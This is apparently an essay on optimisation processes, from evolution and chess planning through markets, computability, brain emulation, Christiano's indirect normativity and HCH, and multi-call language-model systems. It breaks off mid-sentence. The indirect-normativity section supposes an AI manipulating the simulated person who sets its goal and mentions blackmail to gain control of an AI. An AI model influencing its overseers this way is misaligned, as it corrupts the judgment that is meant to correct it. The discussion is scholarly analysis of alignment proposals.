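Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the planet may remain habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter thought this near-coincidence suggests that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. But the timing also limits how many very unlikely steps evolution can have needed. If it had to pass through $n$ such steps in order, the chance of finishing within a given time is proportional to that time to the power $n$. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the proportion on which it appears within the first four fifths of the habitable period is therefore $0.8^n$, which is 21 per cent for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably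 fewer than eight such steps, with at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

They acknowledge that on most planets, the first nervous systems might be of a kind that can't develop very far, and the animals that have them might prevent a better kind from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the few planets where it did evolve, it would appear on an ordinary schedule, so the timing can't rule this possibility out. This would probably be a smaller problem for engineers, who can abandon a poor design and start again.

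## Human minds and societies as optimisers

An engineer can test a bridge design in a model, such as a calculation or a sketch, and discard it if the bridge would fall down. Natural selection can test designs only in reality, so a faulty bridge would have to be built and fall down before its design was eliminated.

A model can also get people past the low peaks where populations get stuck. Suppose a man wants a better lock on his front door. If he changes only the lock or only the key, he can't get in, so a process that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements would keep the old lock and key. The man can picture both changes together and see that he would be better off.

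In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern adds that brains can plan for events that are decades away or that happen less than once in a lifetime. A couple writing a will can provide for grandchildren they will never meet. Human designers still can't match everything natural selection has made. Yudkowsky, who ranked engineers far above evolution for efficiency, admitted in *Optimization* that they could not yet build a butterfly.

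### How far ahead people look

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that the world's best players didn't reliably look further ahead than amateurs. Even grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations, according to *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998). Many psychologists concluded that chess skill is mostly pattern recognition, which leads strong players to good moves quickly. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot might have tested too few people to detect a difference in how far ahead they looked.

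Gobet gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels, and allowed them up to thirty minutes to choose a move. He measured search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. The masters averaged 5.0 plies, and the other groups 4.6, 3.7 and 2.9. These results partly support Holding's view that stronger players search deeper, though only the difference between the top and bottom groups was statistically significant. Depth explained about 19 per cent of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves. Masters were also more selective, considering an average of 3.2 different first moves, compared with 6.5 in the third group. The longest line, 23 plies, came from a player in that third group.

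The results depend heavily on the position. Campitelli and Gobet used complex positions and found that stronger players searched much more deeply, and some figures for strong masters were ten times those in earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, tested 22 players, including six grandmasters, on two positions, and their findings supported de Groot's overall conclusions. A likely explanation is that experts rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate when the position is hard and they have enough time.

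People who think aloud may leave things out. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead inferred planning depth from players' moves. Their game has a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. There are about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions. They built a computer model that scores positions by counting useful patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations and sometimes misses a pattern. They fitted the model to each player. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the fitted model finds, counting both sides' moves.

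In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted about 41 per cent of the moves that had not been used to fit it. In a separate experiment with ten people, its calculations tended to cover the squares that the players looked at.

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their ratings by 90 points on the scale that chess players use. A player with a 90-point advantage can expect about 63 per cent of the points in a match. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Players also became slightly worse at judging the value of patterns, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. The remaining 15 points or so are unexplained. Planning depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a phone version of the game.

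That planning depth increases with practice is better established than how deep players plan. The model estimates that most players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report. The model's search stops at a random point, so it often continues after the choice of move has settled. A more sensible stopping rule gives lower estimates, but they still rise with practice.

### Why people stop thinking

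In another of these experiments, thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they didn't play any better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit.

Resource-rational analysis treats thinking as something people have to pay for in time and effort, and asks how much of it is worth buying. Ideally, a person goes on thinking as long as

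$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best option after more thought}] - \text{value of the best option now} > \text{cost of the thought}$$

Suppose a woman expects to get £100 worth of enjoyment from one hotel and £90 from another at the same price. If she reads the second hotel's reviews, there is a one in four chance she will learn that it is worth £120 to her, and otherwise she will learn that it is worth £80. She would change her mind only in the first case and would then gain £20, so reading the reviews is worth £5 on average. She should read them if that takes less than £5 worth of her time, and otherwise book the first hotel at once.

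People seem to look only a short way ahead when they play a game for the first time. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, each game only once. A model that looks one move ahead predicted their choices better than one that looks about five moves ahead. The shallow model examines about 1/500 as many positions, yet its evaluations of the games are well correlated with those of perfect play. That seems a reasonable trade-off for someone who will play a game only once. The shallow model did poorly on some unusual games, such as those in which completing a row loses.

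*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people think harder when a problem requires it. Volunteers had a minute to trace a path on their phones that collected every gem in a grid without passing through any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required planning as many as eight gems ahead. The experimenters compared each person's path, up to the first correction, with the paths of eight planning programs that differed only in how many gems ahead they looked. For each level of difficulty, the best match was the program that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle. The analysis covered only the 65 of 160 recruits who had tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, and they may have been unusually keen.

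Resource-rational analysis has a problem similar to that of the motionless stone, because a researcher who is free to choose how heavily to penalise thinking can make any stopping point look sensible. The account explains something only if the penalty comes from other evidence and predicts new behaviour. People also can't easily know what further thought would achieve without doing it, so they may rely on a rough cue, such as having reached the same answer several times. Van Opheusden and colleagues used a rule that ends the search when the choice is unlikely to change. It predicted how long players took only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.35.

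### One builder or a whole society

A reader of *Optimization* doubted that a single person could be a powerful optimiser. He thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but would probably manage only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle, if he were stranded on a desert island. Someone with the same genes would also achieve very different things if they grew up in the early 1900s rather than today.

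Yudkowsky agreed and gave his example of the nuclear power plant in reply, though he added that much extra effort goes in at the end. Another reader then asked whether one could say if a wagon in 1850 took more optimisation than a car in 1950, and got no answer.

Measuring a person's optimisation power is difficult because the result depends on the default chosen for comparison. The designer of a new car has hit a very small target if the default is a random heap of parts, but she may have added only a few bits if the default is what her company would have built without her, since a colleague would have designed something similar.

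In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local people made into flour, but apparently left out steps that make it safe. Both men were as intelligent as the local people but lacked their knowledge of how to live there, and both died.

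In 2013 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues tested how a skill builds up over ten "generations" of people in a laboratory. The task was to edit an image with unfamiliar software. Each learner could learn from one member of the previous generation in one version of the experiment, and from five in the other. Learners with five teachers combined what different people had worked out, and performance rose over the ten generations, while it did not improve among those with one teacher. By the last generation, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots, and the skill decayed faster when learners had only one teacher. The participants were ordinary adults with language and schooling, so neither experiment can show how culture began.

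Gwern doubts that traditions contain much useful knowledge. Whole cultures seldom die out, and when one does, the cause usually has little to do with most of its beliefs. Farming methods improved because a bad harvest gives quick, obvious feedback. Most traditional medicine was useless or harmful, because patients often recover whatever the healer does. This is a strong argument against the idea that cultures improve by competing to survive. But the software skill improved without any group dying out, because learners could copy the best parts of what they saw. Gwern's point about feedback applies here too, since the learners could see how well their pictures had turned out.

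### The difference a brain makes

Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but they have built nothing like human culture. The obvious explanation is their brains, which are about a third the size of ours. Several psychologists have raised chimpanzees in their homes, surrounded by human language and tools. Some learned signs or symbols, but none came close to an ordinary child's language, so growing up among humans is evidently not enough for a chimpanzee to acquire human culture.

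The relevant difference may be learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone. This result fits Henrich's view that human brains are specially suited to acquiring culture. The result doesn't show that adults reason no better than chimpanzees, since the children had years of development ahead.

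Burke and Wills had normal brains but lacked the local culture, and the chimpanzees raised in human homes lacked human brains. The comparisons show that culture and a human brain are both necessary, but not how much each contributes. Just as bread needs both flour and an oven, the result depends on having both, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human progress is fast because people pass on some of what they learn, so knowledge accumulates, whereas most animals' learning is lost when they die. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn permanently enters the culture, culture still advances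 about 100,000 times faster than genes.

This calculation assumes that an update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because he considers the brain the better learner. But much of what a child learns, such as walking and the names of colours, adds nothing to what the adults around her know. In David MacKay's model, selection can also gain tens of bits in one generation. If it gained 40, and each brain update were worth one bit, the advantage Pope calculates for culture would shrink to a factor of about 3,000. The share that culture keeps is also a guess, though it would have to be about 100,000 times smaller to remove the advantage. The estimate makes it plausible that culture is much faster than genetic change, but the figure could be wrong by a large factor.

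Pope made the estimate to argue against the prediction that AI's abilities will leap during training, as human abilities did. He thinks the human leap happened because evolution had been discarding nearly everything that brains learned, and that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate.

### Prices

Inherited knowledge is spread across millions of people, so a society needs some way to combine the right pieces. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of this happens through prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it. The miners and manufacturers don't need to know about each other's business. Hayek thought no planner could collect all these facts, partly because many of them concern particular times and places and are known only to the people there.

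Markets do well on several criteria for a powerful optimiser. They are general, since people can trade almost anything. They are also fairly robust. When frost ruins a coffee crop, the price rises, some drinkers switch to tea and growers elsewhere plant more. A government can also redirect a market with a tax. It is harder to say what a market optimises. A commenter on *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* cites theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, traders reach a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The commenter calls these assumptions "ludicrously unrealistic", since they include perfect information. Such a state may also be terrible. If one man owns all the food, feeding anyone else might make him slightly worse off.

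Even under favourable assumptions, the prices at which supply equals demand may be very hard to find. In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues studied markets in which each buyer's total satisfaction is the sum of the satisfaction from each good, and each extra unit of a good adds no more than the last. They proved that finding prices that balance such a market, even approximately, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every PPAD problem has an answer, but the known methods can take an enormous number of steps to find it. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the hardest of these problems. If so, real traders can't always find such prices quickly either, because a computer could simulate their bargaining. Like the results on hard fitness landscapes, this result concerns the worst case, and everyday markets may be much easier.

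### Firms and bankruptcy

Gwern calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares the offers that people make, but somebody has to think of them first, and most of that thinking happens inside firms, where managers give orders instead of taking bids. A supermarket manager, for example, assigns staff to stack the shelves rather than auctioning the job each morning. Large companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, which Soviet planners lacked the computing power to solve.

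In Gwern's account, a firm combines two optimisers. The inner one is its managers and their software, which plan quickly but may optimise for the wrong thing. The outer one is bankruptcy, which is slow and wasteful but depends on whether the firm can cover its costs. A restaurant's managers might cut the cost of every dish, and the accounts could improve each month even as regulars leave, until too few customers remain to pay the rent. Gwern describes evolution and the brain in the same way, with reproduction as the slow outer check on what brains learn.

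The outer check, whether a firm survives, provides very little information. Owners who learned only this would get one bit of feedback on perhaps millions of decisions, and could not tell whether the location, the accountant or a new law caused a failure. Comparing many firms would help, since good decisions should be more common among the survivors.

For such gains to accumulate, successful firms would also have to copy themselves, and Gwern argues that they can't. A bacterium's offspring is nearly identical to it, but a company's new division may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful, because those depended on particular people. Large differences in efficiency between firms therefore last for years, and the best firm doesn't fill the economy with copies of itself. A monopoly or a helpful regulator can also keep a badly run firm in business.

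## Whether human deliberation is computable, and whether it can be specified without being understood

A manager planning a budget and a grandmaster choosing a move both do most of their work before they act. The weakest claim about programming this deliberation is that some program could do it. Mathematicians proved a narrower result in the 1930s, which people sometimes mistake for a proof of this claim.

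### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines each step. For example, if the machine is in state 5 and reads a 1, it might erase the 1, move one square to the left and go into state 8. The logician Alonzo Church had already reached an equivalent definition of what can be computed, using a different method. The Church-Turing thesis, in a common wording given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. "Effective" is a technical term for methods, such as algorithms, that a clerk can follow without insight.

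The thesis is therefore about people who are following rules. If a clerk can do long division by rote, a Turing machine can do it too. But when the woman at the station thought of turning her meeting into a phone call, she may not have been following such rules. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the thesis as the claim that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot, which is much stronger than the claim about clerks. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) complained that people who think minds are computers often cite the thesis as if it were a mathematical proof of their view.

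*Computation and the Brain* makes a better argument, that brains seem to work by cause and effect, so a Turing machine could in principle mimic one. But this assumes that a Turing machine could compute any well-defined function, and Turing proved that it can't. For example, no program can correctly tell, for all programs, whether they eventually stop or run for ever. A world could run strictly by cause and effect and still have laws that no computer could compute.

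The argument also requires the premise that a computer can simulate the physics of the brain closely enough. A computer can store a voltage to only finitely many decimal places, but that is probably enough, because neurons are noisy and a person would still be himself if the noise in his brain had been slightly different. A simulation whose errors were smaller than the noise might fail to predict a close decision, but so might a perfect duplicate of him. The physical laws known to matter at the scale of cells also appear to be computable to any accuracy. This is good evidence for the premise, though someone who expects new physics in the brain can still reject it.

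If there is a limit to how finely people can distinguish what they see and hear, it is almost trivial that a program matching a person's behaviour exists. A person who lives for a hundred years would have only finitely many possible histories. A table could list how likely she is to take each action after each history, and any finite table can be turned into a program. The table would be far too large to build, and nobody would know what to write in it. *Computation and the Brain* likewise warns that equivalence to a Turing machine "reveals nothing at all of how the mind-brain actually works".

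### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no program could match a human mathematician, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books in 1989 and 1994. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a program could list everything the system proves. For any consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence $G$ that is true exactly if $F$ does not prove it. If $F$ proved $G$, it would also prove that it had done so, which contradicts $G$. A consistent $F$ therefore can't prove $G$, so $G$ is true.

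Lucas and Penrose's argument, in outline, is:

1. Suppose a program can do all the mathematics that a human mathematician can. Then some formal system $F$ proves exactly the arithmetical statements that she could ever establish.
2. $F$ is consistent, because her reasoning is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, $F$ cannot prove its sentence $G$, which is true.
4. She can know that $F$ is consistent, so she can establish $G$.
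5. She can therefore establish something that $F$ cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. No such program exists.

The main reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that she may be unable to know that $F$ is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove this conditional too. To conclude that $G$ is true, she would have to check a complete description of her own mathematical reasoning, perhaps millions of pages long, and be sure that it never leads to a contradiction, and she might not even recognise the description as hers.

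People have been wrong about this before. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic. In 1902, while the second volume of this work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Penrose answered that mathematicians don't need to inspect the program, because they know that their methods are sound. In 1995 David Chalmers replied that a sufficiently able reasoner who is certain of her own soundness can be led into a contradiction whether or not she is a program. The contradiction therefore comes from her certainty and doesn't show that she isn't a program. Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human could ever solve.

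Turing had considered an objection of this kind in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He accepted that any particular machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free from such limits. People often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does. He added that outdoing one machine in this way does not mean outdoing all machines at once. For example, adding $G$ to $F$ as an axiom produces a system that proves $G$, although the new system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

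Step 2 is also doubtful for ordinary thinking. People often hold contradictory beliefs, and a program that copied them would too. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a fallible program can still guess that $G$ is true. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that choosing between a bus and a taxi is beyond any program.

### Copying a brain

If the physics of the brain can be simulated, one could specify deliberation by copying a brain that already does it. In their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divide the work into scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the images into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer with a simulated body and surroundings. This requires no theory of deliberation, but it does require a good theory of how neurons work and which of their details matter.

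The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard it can be to simulate a nervous system. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strong the connections are, and it leaves out chemical signals between cells that aren't directly connected. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. These measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on the wiring did.

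Researchers have got further with fruit flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation, using the same simple model for every neuron and setting the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. When they activated the cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The simulation doesn't learn, and it leaves out hormones and many of the differences between real cells.

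Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used training to estimate the connection strengths that a fly's wiring diagram leaves out. They simulated the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using its known connections, and adjusted the unknown strengths until the simulated network could detect motion too. The activity of its cells agreed with recordings from many earlier experiments. This worked partly because they already knew what that part of the brain does. Identifying a task that would determine the strengths of all the connections in a human brain would be much harder.

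In mammals, the largest studies still cover only small pieces of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing over 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. It had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has over a million times that volume, and as of 2026 nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain in such detail. A scan also captures the connections at a single moment, so an emulated person could not learn anything new unless the model included rules for how connections change. Those rules would have to come from other experiments.

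### A goal defined by a hypothetical person

One can define something exactly without being able to calculate it. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), gives the example of the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used the same idea to define a goal for an AI in terms of what a simulated person would decide, even if nobody ever runs the simulation. The construction goes roughly as follows:

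1. Choose a person and collect a large amount of data about her brain, such as scans.
2. Define a model of her as the result of an exhaustive search for a program that explains the data.
3. Define an imaginary environment in which she has a computer of unlimited power and as much time as she needs.
4. Let her do whatever she thinks will help her decide what the AI should aim at. She could design a pleasant place to live, create a community to work with, or study ethics for centuries.
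5. Take the number that she finally outputs. The AI's goal is to make this number as high as possible.

She can make the number depend on what the AI does by using her computer to simulate the AI and its world. For example, if she concludes that people should be healthy and free, she can output a higher number when the AI makes them healthy and free. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a simpler version, in which the value of a possible world is how good someone would judge it after idealised reflection.

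The definition includes her deliberation without describing any of its steps. People could therefore put off difficult philosophical questions until someone, perhaps only a hypothetical person, had time to answer them. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursues it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

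The search for a model of the person may find the wrong program. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned that the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might describe the whole universe. Such a program would fit the scans but would not model the person alone, and the construction needs a model that can be moved to a new environment.

The choice of what to model also affects the answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation, but that the capacity for hunger may be part of why people care about others' suffering. A programmer who decides whether the simulated person can get hungry therefore makes an ethical choice.

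The most obvious objection is that no computer could carry out the search or supply unlimited computing power. Defenders reply that the AI only has to reason about the definition's likely result, without running it. People can be fairly confident that a kind woman would not favour torture after centuries of thought, and a clever AI could reach the same conclusion.

A participant in *formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion of the proposal, found a serious problem with this reply. Suppose the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data themselves. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition can include a search for the data that produce this code, so it still picks out the same woman and the same number. But an AI that had only this definition could work out nothing about her,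 so its goal would be exact but give it no usable guidance. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as people would realise what the definition was about and learn more by watching people or asking them. That might work, but only if the AI knows enough else about the world, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Another participant worried that an AI might use up the universe trying to calculate the number exactly.

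The AI might also manipulate the simulated person. Suppose she simulates the AI to see what it would do under different rules for choosing the number. The AI prefers rules that make a high number easy to get, so it has a reason to behave in ways that would lead her to choose one. It can influence her without sending a message, because her choice depends on her predictions of its behaviour. One participant thought this was a strong argument against the whole approach. Another replied that she could refuse to simulate the AI until she knew how to do so safely. This only postpones the danger, because she eventually has to consider what the AI does if the number is to depend on it.

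Participants in *an argument against indirect normativity* raised the related worry that a distant agent might use blackmail to gain control of the AI. One reply was that this could also happen to other AIs, including those with directly specified goals, so the weakness isn't specific to this construction.

Even without interference, her deliberation could go badly. One critic compared the proposal to kidnapping someone and shutting him in a box to answer a moral question, where he might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person would control her own surroundings and could create company. But she could also create an attractive companion and put off the question forever. Christiano also noted that if she realised she was hypothetical, she might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If her values changed in this way, she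 would still produce an exact number, but perhaps not one she would have accepted beforehand.

Christiano later proposed a version that relies on people in the real world, whom the AI protects and who say what they want their own futures to be like. He worried that an AI might be unable to reason about the abstract definition, and that people in the strange circumstances it describes might reach bad conclusions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, still lists a mathematically well-defined measure of good behaviour among the things it needs, "even a slow and impractical one".

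### Splitting a long deliberation into short ones

In 2016 Christiano suggested another way to specify a person's considered judgment, in which nobody needs to think for centuries. Imagine that Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". With a limit on the number of levels, one can write it as

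$$\mathrm{HCH}_0(q) = H(q), \qquad \mathrm{HCH}_{n+1}(q) = H(q;\, \mathrm{HCH}_n)$$

where $H(q)$ is Hugh's answer to question $q$ without help, and $H(q;\, \mathrm{HCH}_n)$ is his answer when he can put other questions to $\mathrm{HCH}_n$.

If someone asks Hugh whether a town should build a bypass, he might ask his copies how many drivers would use it and what it would cost. The copy working on the cost might ask others about the price of land. If each Hugh asks five questions and there are four levels below the top, 781 Hughs take part. If each thinks for an hour, they do over a month of continuous thinking in total. Christiano's original definition had no limit on the number of levels, which can leave the answer undetermined. For example, if every Hugh repeats whatever his copy says, any answer fits the definition.

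One could build something like HCH by replacing the copies with a program that predicts what Hugh would say, but the program's ability would limit what the result could do. It also isn't clear that many separate hours of thought can replace years of study. Someone who studies economics for a decade comes to understand it, whereas the Hugh at the top starts without that understanding and has only an hour. HCH can match the economist only if understanding can be divided into pieces and passed on in short answers.

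The non-profit Ought explained this idea, which it called "factored cognition", in a 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*, and tested it on people. It wanted to know when a group can do complicated thinking if each person sees only a small part of the problem. One experiment used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step was sound without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought (2020) reported that true claims were easier to distinguish from false ones with one or two levels of supporting steps than with none, where results were no better than chance. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was sound, so the method was unreliable even for short arguments.

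In a relay experiment in late 2018, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed their code to someone who had not seen it before. Together they solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Each new programmer presumably had to spend part of the ten minutes working out what the earlier ones had been trying to do.

John Wentworth concluded from cases like these that hard problems generally don't split into small, separate pieces. The proper test is whether a hundred people can do what one person can do in a month when each does only a small part, since otherwise one of them could do all the work. Wentworth accepted that this works on production lines and in some markets, and he was more optimistic about mathematics than about problems involving the real world. But he pointed out that HCH needs every subproblem to split, at every level,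 and that a single failure could ruin the answer. If each of the 781 Hughs has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting a question he can handle, the chance that all of them do is about 0.04 per cent.

Defenders of factored cognition reply that Ought deliberately chose difficult tasks and that its experiments were small. They expected to need much larger trees of questions, perhaps with a computer helping to divide them up. Human organisations also have problems that HCH might avoid, since the copies of Hugh are not competing for promotion. Wentworth answered that each unit would still be imitating a human, so many of the difficulties people have working together would remain. The experiments support his view that splitting problems up adds difficulty, but they don't show that it is impossible, because nobody has tested people in trees as large as HCH would need.

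### A million steps without an error

Much larger trees are possible with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, because a computer can run the same model millions of times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for twenty disks takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, single models had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

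The system, called MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and must return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position on. If each call is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the probability of getting through $s$ steps without an error is

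$$p_{\text{full}} = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

Without voting, a model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. By this formula, its chance is about 35 per cent with a lead of two votes and 99.9 per cent with a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly cheap model, with a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly.

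The formula assumes that errors on different calls are independent. If a model usually makes the same mistake in a particular position, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues therefore threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) were wrong about one time in ten. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of the more general principle that local checks can stop errors from building up along a chain, though the paper's own mathematical model uses a different kind of check.

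The experiment tests whether a system can carry out a known plan, but not whether it can make one. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and they acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. In HCH, by contrast, Hugh has to decide what to ask, and Wentworth expects the trouble to arise there. The result is good evidence against the idea that small error rates must ruin any long chain of reasoning, but it has little bearing on Wentworth's argument.

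The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, because the position of the disks and the last move are all anyone needs to know to apply the strategy. The woman at the station had no such list of what she needed to know, and a copy of her who knew only the bus times and taxi fares could not have thought of the phone call.

Many practical tasks are more like hers. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that the performance of language-model agents, which use software and act over many steps, drops sharply as tasks require more steps that depend on each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that plans go out of date during long tasks and that agents may base new plans on faulty observations. Voting on each step would not necessarily catch such errors, because every voter would have the same bad plan.

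Meyerson and colleagues have also tried having models divide problems into steps. In a preliminary system, some model calls split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposed splits, and others solve the smallest pieces. The system gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but a reliable way to divide multiplication into steps is already known and taught in schools. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

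## Search, and why trying every option fails

The burglar who tried every eight-digit code opened the safe without knowing anything about locks. Computer scientists have designed programs that could solve almost any clearly stated problem this way, given unlimited time. Some of these programs fit on a page and have been proved to work. So deliberation can't be hard to program just because nobody can write down a procedure that would succeed.

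### Trying every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. The method, called Levin search, tries programs rather than possible answers, because one of the programs may use a clever method. It runs every possible program side by side, checks whatever each one prints, and stops at the first correct answer.

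Some programs never stop, so the search has to limit how long each one runs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that works in rounds. In a round with time allowance $t$, a program $l$ bits long runs for at most $t \cdot 2^{-l}$ steps, and the allowance grows from round to round. If $t$ is 1,024, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.

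Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the cost. If some program $p$ of length $l(p)$ finds the answer in time $T_p$, including the time needed to check it, Levin search takes at most about

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot T_p$$

Doubling the program's running time doubles this limit, and so does adding one bit to its length. For a program that is 100 bits long, or about twelve typed characters, and runs for a millionth of a second, the limit is about 40 million billion years.

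Hutter designed an algorithm that avoids multiplying the running time by such a large number. It spends a tenth of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, and another tenth computing those time limits for the given input. It spends the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus some overheads. One overhead is a fixed delay that doubles with each extra bit in the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits means a delay of more than $10^{300}$ steps. Hutter says the method does not help with poorly specified problems.

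A search through programs can succeed if earlier solutions make later ones short. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which can reuse its solutions to earlier problems. It solved the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks.

### An ideal agent in one line

Levin search needs a test that recognises a right answer, and the woman at the station had no such test. AIXI, the ideal agent that ranks first on Legg and Hutter's measure, needs only a stream of numerical rewards. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. In a slightly simplified form, its rule for choosing the action at step $k$ is

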